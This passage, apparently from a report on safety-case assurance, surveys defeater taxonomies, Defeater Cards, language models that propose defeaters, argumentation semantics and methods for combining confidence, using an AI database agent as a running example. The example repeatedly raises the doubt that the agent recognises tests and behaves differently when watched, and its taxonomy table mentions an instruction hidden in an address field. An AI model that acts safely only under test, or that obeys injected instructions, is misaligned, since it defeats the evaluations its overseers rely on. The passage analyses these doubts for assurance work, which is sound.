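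A more serious gap is that Bayes' rule covers only how to respond to new evidence, and some objections contain no new facts. Pollock points out that a conclusion can lose its justification just because someone thinks further. An assessor who has had the task list for weeks may notice only today that no two customers on it share a name. The assessor has no new evidence, but set P(E | not C) too low and has to go back and change it. Much of the criticism of a safety case is like this, including the discovery that an argument is circular. The 53% for test recognition is also of this kind if a critic has only raised the possibility. The calculation then shows how much the objection would matter, but only given a number that someone had to make up.

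Philosophers also disagree about whether undercutting depends on what a belief is based on. An assessor who trusts the agent only because of its access controls has no less reason to trust it after learning that it recognises tests. Scott Sturgeon argued that undercutting defeaters work only together with beliefs about what the challenged belief is based on, and so differ fundamentally from rebutting defeaters. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects this. The dispute matters less for safety cases than for private beliefs, since a safety case has to state which evidence supports which claim.

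Pollock rejected the Bayesian approach. If someone is 99% sure of each of 100 independent premises, the probability that all are true is only 0.37. On the Bayesian approach, a pollster who is 99% sure of each of 100 recorded answers could hardly be justified in reporting the total, which Pollock considers absurd. He also objected that a person with 300 beliefs would have to store about 10⁹⁰ conditional probabilities.

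The pollster's case seems less absurd when the premises are safety claims. If a safety case needs 100 independent claims to be true and each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 63%, and an assessor should want to know that. Storing probabilities is a real problem for a complete set of beliefs, but the assessor of one argument needs only a few. Verheij's *Arguments and Their Strength* keeps Pollock's reasons and defeaters and treats them within standard probability theory. Pollock also acknowledged that his own rules gave correct answers only when all reasons were equally good, but 30,000 clean runs are a better reason than 40.

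It seems best to use Pollock's kinds of defeater to work out what an objection attacks and, when someone can defend the numbers, to use Bayes' rule to estimate how much the objection matters.

### Hazard analysis and the search for defeaters

Engineers have systematic ways of finding what could go wrong with a system. Fault tree analysis works back from a hazard to the events that could cause it, and failure modes analysis works forward from the failure of each part to its consequences. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes both from the search for defeaters, which looks for weaknesses in the safety argument.

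In practice the two overlap. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, note that some published defeaters are ordinary failures, such as a loss of power. They ask whether looking for defeaters is meant to add to safety analysis or replace it, and at what cost. A hazard analysis of the database agent ought to find the hazard that the agent confuses two customers who share a name. But it could easily miss a flaw in the argument, such as the fact that none of the 40 tasks involved two customers who share a name. Searching for defeaters seems most worthwhile for finding flaws of this kind.

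A checklist can make the search less dependent on one person's imagination. Gohar and colleagues built theirs by searching publications from 2004 to 2024 for safety arguments with recorded defeaters. Many papers contained part of an assurance case but no defeaters, and the final set was six safety arguments from ten papers, including the team's own work on small drones. Two researchers independently labelled each defeater, then merged their labels into seven categories.

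| Category | Example for a drone | Example for the database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The battery is new, so the flight will succeed | The model is safe, so the whole system is safe |
| Contextual | The pilot miscalculates the length of the mission | A clerk gives the agent the wrong permissions |
| Evidence validity | The wind tests did not include turbulence | The 40 tasks did not include customers who share a name |
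| Requirements | The published radio range may ignore trees and buildings | Nobody has decided whether a merge counts as a deletion |
| Structural | The transmitter has no backup | The database has no backup |
| Adversarial | Someone jams the radio signal | Someone hides an instruction to the agent in an address field |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence makes the drone hit an obstacle | The agent handles the same task differently each time |

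These categories classify defeaters by where the problem comes from, while Pollock's classify them by what they attack. A contextual defeater can therefore rebut C or undercut a test, depending on how the critic uses it. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap and that a fixed list may discourage people from thinking of defeaters outside it. The uncertainty category includes "unknown unknowns", which can remind a reviewer that the list is incomplete but doesn't identify what is missing. The team tried the list on its own safety case for drone flight permissions and left studies with other users for later.

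Gohar and colleagues took 18 types of logical fallacy from an earlier taxonomy by William Greenwell and colleagues. They illustrate the gambler's fallacy with the argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well, but that argument isn't the gambler's fallacy and isn't entirely mistaken. A hundred clean flights are evidence that the failure rate is below about 3%, provided the flights resemble future ones. A reviewer who followed the example literally would dismiss the argument from the agent's 40 clean runs as a fallacy, when the right objection is that the runs support only a modest claim.

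### Defeater Cards

Finding an objection is not much use if the next reviewer can't tell what it meant or why someone dismissed it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording each one. Its 16 criteria for good records, drawn from a review of 46 papers on safety cases and related fields, include stating who found a defeater, which assumptions it relies on and what risk remains after the response. The table lists the card's fields and fills them in for the doubt about test recognition.

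| Part of the card | Fields | Entry for the database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | ID, tag, type, version, date, status | Evidence validity, version 1, open |
| What? | Affected claim or evidence, description, source | The step from the clean runs to C. The agent may recognise tests. An outside reviewer raised this. |
| Why? | Rationale, underlying assumptions, severity | An unsafe agent could pass. Assumes it can tell the copied database from the real one. High severity. |
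| Who? | Automated tools, people and their expertise | One reviewer who has tested language models |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, phase of the system's life | When real work begins, continuous, in use |
| Where? | Component, operating context | The language model, on real maintenance tasks |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, their reliability and validity, limitations, remaining risks | Access controls block deletions. Inspectors might approve faulty controls. The agent could still corrupt addresses. |

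A last field holds free comments, and there the card can preserve challenges and replies.

In one worked example, a drone combines radar, a camera and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument assumed that several sensors would make detection more reliable, but when they disagreed, the drone switched between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card for this defeater lists radar clutter and partly hidden obstacles as possible causes. The proposed fix stops the camera from pointing too near the sun, which does nothing about radar clutter. A reader can spot this mismatch because the card puts the cause and the fix on one page. The card marks the defeater as open.

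Gohar and colleagues found that some published defeaters are little more than claims that the system might not work, and the cards require people to explain how it might fail. But they also warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers leave out serious defeaters or fill the record with minor ones. Better cards don't prevent this, and many resolved cards may even make such a record more persuasive. So far the evidence for the cards is two case studies by the people who designed them, plus a public collection of twelve more cards.

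### Language models that propose defeaters

*Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* proposed using language models for this search, partly because eliminative argumentation doesn't guarantee that engineers will find every relevant defeater. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) report an early experiment with GPT-3.5 on two assurance cases for which people had already written defeaters, 103 for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system and 20 for a drone battery. The prompt told the model to act as an expert safety analyst and gave it one claim at a time, with no examples or further information about the system.

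Two of the researchers compared the answers with the human lists. In both cases, the model fully matched more than half of the listed defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123 altogether. Many of those were doubts about an assumption behind the claim. For example, one claim was that the collider's protection system monitors a 10 MHz signal. The analysts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but the model's answer did not include this question.

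The researchers then asked the model for more defeaters for the drone battery, and judged five of the new ones reasonable. In one, the drone drains its battery dodging interference, such as attacks by birds, which do happen. The model also produced repetitive and far-fetched suggestions, including budget problems. The researchers don't report how often it did this, so we can't tell how much reading it took to find each useful defeater.

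Graydon and Lehman, who work at NASA, reviewed 14 publications on language models and assurance arguments and concluded that none had shown that the idea works. A model can match a published list by reproducing text from its training data. This is less likely for the drone battery case, because the team had only recently written it. Graydon and Lehman also doubt whether small academic examples make a good standard, since a real aircraft safety argument involves far more.

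*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) later reported that, of the 171 defeaters Viger, Murphy and colleagues generated, about 52% were specific about what was wrong, where and why, and about 5% were beyond repair. Eight practitioners also used the method while developing assurance cases and adopted about 32% of its suggestions. They found it most useful as a check after their own first attempt.

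Viger argues that a model's mistakes are fairly harmless here, because an invented objection causes needless doubt rather than false confidence. That is true of each objection separately, but engineers who have just dealt with 50 objections from a model may feel they have searched thoroughly and stop looking. Graydon and Lehman worry about this sort of effect, because supervising a model is a different task from thinking up objections and nobody knows how well people supervise.

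Experts also disagree on which suggestions are good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reanalysed the scores two reviewers gave the defeaters from Viger's study. Each reviewer scored the "what", "where" and "why" of every defeater from 0 to 2. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. For the "why" of the car defeaters, the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75, slightly fewer than chance would predict.

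Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier to do the scoring instead and report an average accuracy score (F1) of 0.84, but it scored only 0.43 to 0.69 against each reviewer separately. It gave the top mark to 169 of the 184 "what" and "why" parts in its test set, so it hardly separated good defeaters from bad ones. They also report that the classifier agreed with the reviewers better than the reviewers agreed with each other, but the test set consisted of defeaters on which the reviewers had disagreed, so almost any third opinion would have done the same.

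Researchers have also begun to use language models for the wider task of reviewing assurance cases. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) does this with formal rules that describe a well-built case.

### Defeaters that everyone missed

All of these studies count the defeaters that someone found. To measure how many remain, researchers would need a complete list, which would make the search unnecessary.

The overlap between the defeaters that people and models find allows a rough estimate of how many both miss, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. In the practitioner study, people alone found about 23% of the defeaters and the model alone found about 30%. If these are shares of all the defeaters found, both found the other 47%. For every 100 defeaters found, people found 70, and the model found 47 of those, or 67%. If the model also finds 67% of the defeaters that people miss, the 30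 it found alone come from a total of about 45, which leaves about 15 undiscovered.

This assumes that people and models miss things independently, which is doubtful. Language models learn from human writing, and GPT-3.5 did worst on unstated assumptions, which people also tend to overlook. If both tend to miss the same defeaters, the number missed is higher than 15, perhaps much higher.

None of these experiments compared engineers using a model with engineers using a checklist, or with engineers who spent the extra hours thinking. Graydon and Lehman suggest that if models have learned common patterns of defeaters, engineers could get the same patterns from a checklist. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. Newer models may well find more, but a better score against a human list would still not show what the list omits.

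Researchers could plant flaws in a safety case and count how many each method finds, but this would only test for flaws that somebody had already thought of. They could instead use a safety case whose flaws came to light after an accident, such as the Nimrod's. However, any recent model has probably been trained on Haddon-Cave's report, which describes those flaws.

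## Rules for deciding which claims survive objections

Once critics have raised their objections and the developers have replied, someone has to work out which claims still stand. Researchers have proposed several sets of rules for this, and the rules can give different verdicts on the same exchange. Take this one about the database agent:

- **Claim:** The agent does not delete records without approval (C), because all 40 test runs were clean.
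- **Objection:** The agent recognised the tests, so the clean runs don't show how it will behave in real work.
- **Reply:** The agent did not recognise the tests, because the copy of the database looked exactly like the real one.

### Dung's graphs of attacks

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) represents a dispute as a graph. Each argument is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first argument attacks the second. The graph leaves out what the arguments say and how strong they are. In the exchange about the agent, the objection attacks the claim and the reply attacks the objection.

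Bloomfield and Rushby describe the usual way of labelling such a graph. An argument is "in" if all its attackers are out, "out" if at least one attacker is in, and "undecided" otherwise. Nothing attacks the reply, so it is in, which puts the objection out and the claim back in. This recovery is called reinstatement. Dung sums up the principle with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". If the critic then attacks the reply, perhaps by finding a visible difference between the two databases, all three labels flip.

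Dung's definitions use sets of arguments instead of labels. A set defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. A set is admissible if none of its members attack each other and it defends all of them. The claim alone is not admissible, because it does not attack the objection, but the claim and the reply together are. To find what a cautious person should accept, one starts with the empty set, adds every argument that the set defends, and repeats until nothing changes. The first pass adds the reply and the second adds the claim. He calls the result the grounded extension.

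It is harder to decide which claims survive when two arguments attack each other. Dung uses the standard example of Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker, but presumably not one because he was a Republican. Similarly, the critic might have evidence that the agent recognised the tests, so that the objection and the reply contradict each other. This gives two admissible sets that can't be enlarged, which Dung calls preferred extensions. One contains the reply and the claim, and the other contains only the objection. The grounded extension is empty, because neither the reply nor the objection can be defended without assuming that it is right. An assessor deciding about release should use the grounded extension, since anyone free to choose between the preferred extensions could pick the one that favours release.

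However, the grounded extension can exclude too much. Suppose the objection is that the agent recognised the tests from the database's name. One engineer replies that the copy had the same name as the real database. Another says it had a different name, but the agent never saw that name. The replies contradict each other, so the grounded extension is empty and the claim is undecided. But the objection fails whichever engineer is right, so the claim belongs to both preferred extensions. An assessor might reasonably accept the claim, or might worry that the engineers have made other mistakes about the tests.

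For safety cases, a bigger problem is that an argument nobody attacks is automatically accepted. Forty easy tasks would establish C as well as 40 realistic ones if no critic objected. Reinstatement is also all or nothing. In the earlier calculation, the suspicion that 53% of unsafe agents would recognise the tests lowered the probability of C from 0.83 to 0.61. If the developers' reply convinces the assessor that only 10% would, the probability rises only to 0.78, but on Dung's graph C is fully reinstated.

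### The three values of Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and colleagues give each claim in an Assurance 2.0 case one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported, unless the developers have justified it as an assumption. A parent claim is true if all its subclaims and its side-claim are true. Under these rules a claim needs support even if nobody attacks it, which avoids one of the problems with Dung's graphs.

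Defeaters override these values. C becomes unsupported as soon as a critic attaches a defeater to it, however good the evidence for C is. Every claim above C becomes unsupported too, up to the top claim. C stays unsupported if investigation sustains the defeater. Readers of the safety case therefore have to look at the defeater to find out whether it needs more investigation or whether the developers need to change the argument or the system. If investigation shows that the defeater is false, C returns to its earlier value. The developers can keep the refuted defeater as a comment for later readers who have the same doubt.

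A sustained defeater doesn't normally show that its target is false, because it may only undercut the support for it. Similarly, a false subclaim leaves its parent claim unsupported rather than false. Suppose the developers argue that the agent never deletes records without approval because the access controls block every unapproved deletion, and engineers then find a fault in the controls. It doesn't follow that the agent deletes records without approval, since it may never try. Inferring that it does would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which moves from "if A then B" and "not A" to "not B". The inference would be valid if the subclaims were equivalent to the parent claim, but the Assurance 2.0 software can't identify those cases because it doesn't interpret the wording of claims.

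The difference between "unsupported" and "false" matters to engineers deciding what to fix, but often matters less to the person deciding whether to release the system. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that if the claim is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", then "unsupported" means the same in practice as "false".

### Whether a reply restores the original claim

Most defeaters in Assurance 2.0 are exploratory, meaning that they record a doubt about a claim without being its negation. An exact defeater is the negation of its target, so exactly one of the two is true. Developers have to mark a defeater as exact themselves, because the software can't detect this.

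This distinction determines what happens to the claim about the agent. In their introduction, Bloomfield and colleagues write that a good argument for a second-level defeater refutes the first-level one, which would restore the original claim. But under the rules they then set out, an ordinary second-level defeater only makes the first one unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still leaves its target unsupported. The table applies those rules to several replies, assuming the rest of the argument for C is sound.

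| Reply to "the agent recognised the tests" | Value of the objection | Value of C |
|---|---|---|
| None | True or unsupported | Unsupported |
| Sustained ordinary defeater: "the reviewer misread the agent's notes" | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Sustained exact defeater: "the agent did not recognise the tests" | False | True |
| Strong counter-evidence: the agent's notes call the database the live one | False | True |

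So an ordinary reply does not restore C. Only an exact defeater aimed directly at the objection, or evidence that contradicts the objection, can restore it. If these rules are right, the introduction is wrong. On Dung's graph, showing that the reviewer misread the notes would have been enough to restore C.

The stricter result makes some sense for safety, because the agent may have recognised the tests even if the reviewer misread the notes. But it also lets a critic with no evidence keep a safety case unresolved until the developers prove the critic wrong or persuade people to dismiss the doubt as unwarranted.

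The rules also fit poorly with the advice on replies from Bloomfield and colleagues, who warn against answering "not A" with "not not A", because it makes no progress, and recommend attacking the claims that support the objection. That is good advice, but under the rules a successful attack of this kind leaves the objection unsupported, and so leaves C unsupported as well.

In their worked example, an electrician has installed a light and argues that it works because the bulb, switch and wiring are all fine. A critic objects that this is not enough, because any of the three could fail soon. One part of the objection is that the bulb will soon wear out. The electrician answers that part with an exact defeater, supported by evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED. That part becomes false, but the doubts about the switch and wiring are still open, so both the objection and the claim that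 the light is OK are unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this result useful because it shows that the argument needs to be extended to cover future failures.

Refuting the other two doubts would not help, though. Under this rule, an objection that offers several alternatives is true if any of them is true and otherwise unsupported, so it is never false. Taken literally, the rule means that no eliminative argument can succeed, even one that removes every doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they present an eliminative argument as a good one. They could repair the rule by making the objection false when every alternative is false and someone has justified the claim that the list of alternatives is complete.

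Exact defeaters have a drawback of their own. When developers aim one at an objection, the software ignores any argument the critic has built beneath that objection. The critic can still attack the developers' reply, but has to start again.

People can work around most of this by hand. When Bloomfield and colleagues published the rules in May 2024, the software did not yet handle the value "false". Bloomfield and Rushby let developers mark a defeater as "addressed" if they are satisfied that it fails and explain why. This is quicker than building a full refutation, but the result depends on the explanation, which an assessor has to read.

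### The same rules as a computer program

Bloomfield and colleagues also translated their rules into logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and "if" rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They use the s(CASP) system, partly because it has two kinds of negation. Strict negation, written with a minus sign, means something is provably false, while weak negation, written NOT, means only that nobody has proved it true.

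With the objection attached, the rule for C looks roughly like this, where the symbol ":-" means "if":

`C :- clean_runs, tests_otherwise_sound, -recognised`

C follows if the runs were clean, the tests were otherwise sound and the program can prove that the agent did not recognise the tests. The last condition is there only because somebody raised the objection. If it were "NOT recognised" instead, C would follow until somebody proved that the agent had recognised the tests. The choice of negation symbol determines whether an unresolved objection blocks the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues chose the cautious option, in which it does.

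An exact reply adds two rules:

`-recognised :- unaware`

`recognised :- -unaware`

Once the developers have proved that the agent was unaware of the tests, the program derives "-recognised" and then C. An ordinary reply adds only a condition to the critic's own rule:

`recognised :- reviewer_report, -misread`

If the reviewer did misread the notes, this rule no longer proves that the agent recognised the tests. C is still unproved, because nothing proves that the agent didn't recognise them. The program therefore matches the rules but not the introduction.

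Programs like this could trace the effects of each objection through a large safety case, so people wouldn't have to. A person would still have to decide whether the reviewer's reading of the notes was reasonable and enter that as a fact.

### Carneades and standards of proof

Neither Dung's graphs nor the three values take account of how strong the reply is compared with the objection. Carneades, a model named after an ancient Greek sceptic, does. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, collect the arguments for and against each statement, rank them by strength where they can, and apply a standard of proof. An argument counts only if its premises hold. They define three standards:

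- **Scintilla of evidence:** there is at least one argument for the statement.
- **Best argument:** some argument for it outranks every argument against it.
- **Dialectical validity:** there is at least one argument for it and none against it.

In Carneades, the argument from the clean runs to C has an exception, "unless the agent recognised the tests". The exception defeats the argument only if the exception meets its own standard of proof. The critic's evidence is an argument for the exception, and the developers' reply is one against it. The table shows whether C survives under each standard. I have added a fourth rule, which Gordon and colleagues construct from the best-argument standard by swapping the two sides.

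| Standard for accepting "the agent recognised the tests" | Reply weaker than objection | Equally strong | Reply stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | C fails | C fails | C fails |
| Best argument | C fails | C survives | C survives |
| Dialectical validity | C survives | C survives | C survives |
| Accept it unless the reply is stronger | C fails | C fails | C survives |

The stricter the standard an objection must meet, the easier it is for developers to answer. Even a weak reply defeats a strong objection under dialectical validity, while no reply is good enough under scintilla of evidence.

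Gordon and colleagues apply the last rule in the table to a murder trial. The defendant pleads self-defence. One witness testifies that the victim attacked with a knife, and another that the defendant had time to run away. If the two testimonies are equally strong, a criminal court has to accept self-defence, because the prosecution must persuade the jury that the defendant did not act in self-defence. A civil court would not accept it, because there the defendant must persuade the court.

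Safety cases need a similar rule for which side loses a tie. Suppose two equally credible experts disagree about whether the agent recognised the tests. Under the best-argument standard, the objection fails, and C survives as if nobody had raised it. Some logicians, including David Makinson and Karl Schlechta, have argued that an argument in this position should still be able to interfere with others, because it is neither accepted nor fully defeated. Gordon and colleagues answer that the objection has lost because it did not meet the chosen standard.

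That answer works for a court, which has to reach a verdict. It is much less convincing for the agent, because an even split between experts on whether the tests worked is a good reason not to rely on those tests. Assessors who use Carneades should choose the last rule in the table for any objection that could hide a serious hazard. They could also treat one argument as stronger than another only if it is stronger by a wide margin, adapting a suggestion that Gordon and colleagues discuss for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

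Carneades always gives a definite answer, partly because it doesn't allow circular chains of argument. But it doesn't determine which argument is stronger. A jury does that in a trial, and the assessor would have to do it for the agent, perhaps by estimating likelihood ratios.

### Use in safety-case tools

Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of drawing claims and evidence as a diagram. *A Supplemental Notation of GSN Aiming for Dealing with Changes of Assurance* (Takai and Kido, 2014) extends GSN to handle system changes that challenge an established safety case, and its case study suggests that the extension makes such changes easier to manage. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the extension builds on the ideas in Carneades, and the commercial tool Astah GSN implements it.

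GSN also has an extension for objections. Engineers draw a special arrow from a challenge to the part of the diagram it disputes, and put a large X through anything refuted. Under the GSN standard, experts judge how much of the argument a refutation affects, and are expected to redraw the argument in most cases. This is less rigorous than the rules of Assurance 2.0, but it doesn't produce odd results such as an eliminative argument that can never succeed.

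### Decisions that cannot wait

Bloomfield and Rushby looked at Dung's theory, Carneades and several related systems, and borrowed little from them. Their main reason is that these systems draw conclusions while people still disagree. Their example is an emergency physician, who has to treat a patient on incomplete and conflicting information and change the treatment as test results arrive. They argue that a safety case should be finished before anyone relies on it, and that a finished case may have some gaps but no contradictions. In their view, a defeater should be active only while people are writing or examining the case, and during that time assessors need to know which parts are in doubt, not which side has the stronger argument so far.

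This is persuasive when the company has not yet released the agent. Clerks can go on merging duplicate records while the engineers find out whether the agent recognised the tests. Waiting harms nobody in the way that a physician's inaction harms a patient. Developers may feel that they can't wait because a competitor is about to release something similar, but if commercial pressure counted as an emergency, almost every release would qualify.

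It is less persuasive for a system that people already depend on. Suppose thousands of patients use the insulin pump when someone discovers that a hazard may be missing from its hazard log. The top claim becomes unsupported, but taking away the pumps could also kill people. Calling the claim unsupported is correct, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the two dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to accept a doubt knowingly if the risk is small enough, but a possible fatal hazard wouldn't qualify.

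In such a case, someone has to reason with the conflict unresolved, as the physician does. Suppose the company has been using the agent for months when the objection about test recognition comes up, and the assessor's probability for C falls to 0.61. If an unsafe agent deletes records on 4% of tasks, the company should expect about 16 harmful tasks in every 1,000. It should switch back to clerks while it investigates if they make the same mistake 5 times in 1,000, but if they make it 30 times, switching back would probably do more harm than good. These numbers are rough, but the decision requires comparing the agent with the clerks, and neither Dung's labels nor the three values include that comparison.

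The Assurance 2.0 rules are still useful in an emergency because they show which claims an objection affects. If the doubt about test recognition affects only the claim about deletions, the company could stop the agent from merging records and let it keep correcting addresses while the engineers investigate.

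## Combining evidence and doubt into one level of confidence

A claim can survive every objection and still be doubtful, so an assessor also needs to know how confident to be in the top claim. Engineers have proposed many ways to calculate this from the confidence in each subclaim.

### The product rule and the sum of doubts

Suppose the safety case for the database agent has two subclaims. The first, C, is that the agent does not delete records without approval. The second is that it does not put wrong addresses on records. After seeing all the evidence, the assessor has a confidence of 0.95 in C and 0.90 in the second.

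The product rule multiplies the two:

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

This is the probability that both claims are true, provided they are independent. The sum of doubts adds up the probabilities that each claim is false and subtracts the total from 1:

1 − (0.05 + 0.10) = 0.85

The second result is a lower bound on the probability that both claims are true, and it holds however the claims depend on each other. In the worst case, the two claims are never false together, so the chance that one of them is false is 0.15 and the chance that both are true is 0.85. In the best case, C is false only when the claim about addresses is also false, and both are true with probability 0.90. An assessor who knows nothing about the dependence can therefore still place this probability between 0.85 and 0.90.

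If ten subclaims each have a confidence of 0.99, the product rule gives an overall confidence of 0.904 and the sum of doubts gives 0.90. The two rules diverge when confidence is lower. With ten subclaims at 0.9, the product rule gives 0.35 and the sum of doubts gives 0. Both calculations must also include the side-claim that the subclaims cover every hazard. Under the product rule, a confidence of 0.9 in that side-claim would reduce the agent's 0.855 to 0.77.

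Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both rules and now keep them for special cases. They found that the result for a large safety case is always very low and hardly depends on how the argument is built. Developers who split a claim into ten steps also seem to lose confidence by being thorough, but some of that loss may be justified. If ten parts of a claim are independent and all necessary, a confidence of 0.9 in the whole requires about 0.99 in each part. Someone who gives 0.9 to both the whole and each part is being inconsistent, and their estimate for the whole may be the wrong one.

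### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent dependence directly. It is a diagram in which each point stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first influences the second. Each point has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the points that influence it. Software then applies Bayes' rule to the whole diagram.

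Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with four parts: a specification, the system built from it, the test oracle and the test result. Engineers derive both the system and the oracle from the specification, so a mistake in it can cause errors in both. The specification is correct with probability 0.99. If it is correct, the system is correct with probability 0.99 and the oracle with probability 0.95. If it is wrong, those figures drop to 0.5 and 0.02. An incorrect system passes its tests 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% with an incorrect one.

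From these figures, an incorrect system has about a 14% chance of passing. (Bloomfield and Rushby report 33%, which doesn't follow from the probabilities they print.) If the oracle were just as reliable overall but its faults were independent of the specification, the chance would be only about 6%. The first figure is higher because an incorrect system suggests that the specification is wrong, and when the specification is wrong, the oracle is usually bad too.

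The drawback is that someone has to supply many probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that theirs were "plucked from the air". Software also can't build the network from the safety case, because a safety case doesn't normally record how its subclaims depend on each other. A person has to work out those dependencies, which may be the most useful part of the exercise.

### When a second line of evidence lowers confidence

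Developers often support one claim with two different kinds of evidence, hoping that each will make up for the other's weaknesses. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a Bayesian network to study how well this works. The claim they examined was that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. It was supported by a test with no failures and a formal proof that the system matched its specification, a combination that a British defence standard had suggested.

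Most users of such networks put in numbers and read off the answer. Littlewood and Wright left 12 probabilities as symbols and worked out formulas to see which beliefs made the second line worthwhile. They analysed only the case in which both lines succeed completely, because some safety-critical industries would accept nothing less.

In one reasonably plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt about the claim to a third of what it was, a smaller gain than people might expect. If two independent lines of evidence each justified 90% confidence, one might hope for 99% from both, which would cut the doubt to a tenth. Littlewood and Wright are sceptical of such claims, since a wrong specification can undermine both the tests and the proof.

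They also found that a completely successful second line can sometimes lower confidence. In the database agent example, suppose the company defines "unapproved deletion", and there is a 10% chance that the definition is too loose, perhaps because it leaves out records lost in a merge. The program that checks the logs uses this definition. With a good definition, an unsafe agent gets clean logs 20% of the time, as before. With a loose one, it gets them 95% of the time, just as a safe agent does.

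Engineers then use the same definition to try to prove that the agent can't make an unapproved deletion. With a good definition, the proof is difficult, and they succeed for 20% of safe agents and, by mistake, for 5% of unsafe ones. With a loose definition, they succeed for 90% of agents, whether safe or unsafe.

| Evidence | Probability of C | Probability that the definition is too loose |
|---|---|---|
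| None | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Proof only | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Clean runs only | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Clean runs and proof | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The proof and the clean runs each support C on their own, but adding the proof to the clean runs lowers confidence in C from 0.78 to 0.73. This is because the proof makes it much more likely that the definition is too loose, and if it is, the clean runs are only weak evidence for C.

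In this example, the effect occurs only if both lines of evidence rely on the same assumption and the proof is much easier when that assumption is wrong. The proof must also be weak evidence when the assumption is right. If the engineers could complete it for 50% of safe agents under a good definition, instead of 20%, the two lines together would raise C to 0.84. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts' beliefs about real systems would ever produce the effect. Still, an assessor who hears that a difficult proof was surprisingly easy to complete has good reason to reread the definition.

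### Dempster-Shafer belief functions

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these two cases. The assessor divides a total "mass" of 1 among the possibilities, and may give some of it to a set of possibilities without choosing between them.

For example, the assessor might use the agent's test results to assign a mass of 0.6 to "safe" and the remaining 0.4 to "safe or unsafe". The belief in a claim is the mass committed to it, here 0.6. The claim's plausibility is 1 minus the belief in its negation. No evidence supports "unsafe" yet, so the plausibility of "safe" is 1.

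Dempster's rule combines two independent sources by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other and assigning each product to the outcomes that both masses allow. Suppose a design review puts 0.5 on "safe" and leaves 0.5 undecided, while the other source puts 0.6 on "safe" and leaves 0.4 undecided. The mass that stays undecided is the product of the two undecided masses, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The combined belief that the agent is safe is therefore 0.8.

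The rule can go badly wrong when the sources conflict. If two possibilities have nothing in common, it discards their mass and scales up the rest to add up to 1. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed the problem with an example about two doctors, adapted here to missing customer records. One engineer puts 0.99 on a faulty merge and 0.01 on a faulty backup. Another puts 0.99 on wrong permissions and 0.01 on a faulty backup. The backup is the only cause that both allow, and it gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 and scales the backup's share up to 1, which makes the backup certainly to blame, although both engineers thought this very unlikely.

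The engineers are partly at fault, because each completely ruled out the other's explanation. If each had moved just 0.01 from their favourite cause to "any of these", the rule would have put 0.49 on the merge and 0.49 on the permissions. That answer is more sensible, but it still comes from scaling up the 2% of the mass that remains. It also doesn't show that the engineers flatly disagreed, which would be the most important thing to know in a safety case.

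Researchers have proposed many other combination rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory. They also think people have used it for too many things at once in safety cases: checking whether the argument is sound, weighing the objections and measuring the argument's strength.

### How twelve proposals performed

Graydon and Holloway examined five proposals that used Bayesian networks, six based on Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, and one that used weighted averages. Most of the proposers offered a single worked example with a believable answer, and only two proposals came with any empirical assessment.

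Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each example. They then looked for a variation that gave an implausible answer, keeping the proposers' argument structures, rules and weights where they could, so that nobody could blame the result on misuse. They found such variations for nine of the twelve. They had not managed to reproduce the published example for two of the other three.

One of the clearest failures involved a method by Zhao and colleagues. Their example was an argument that a system was safe because its makers had identified and eliminated two hazards. With 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete, the method gave 89.5% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%, so the result hardly depended on whether anyone had looked for the hazards properly.

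Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of the other failures. Some methods give high confidence to an argument with 19 strong subclaims and one very weak one, because the strong ones outweigh it. Averaging also makes the result depend on how the developers divide the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if the developers split the stronger one into ten, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. A method by Cyra and Górski has the opposite fault. One of its formulas behaves much like the product rule, so a single slightly weaker subclaim sharply lowers the result.

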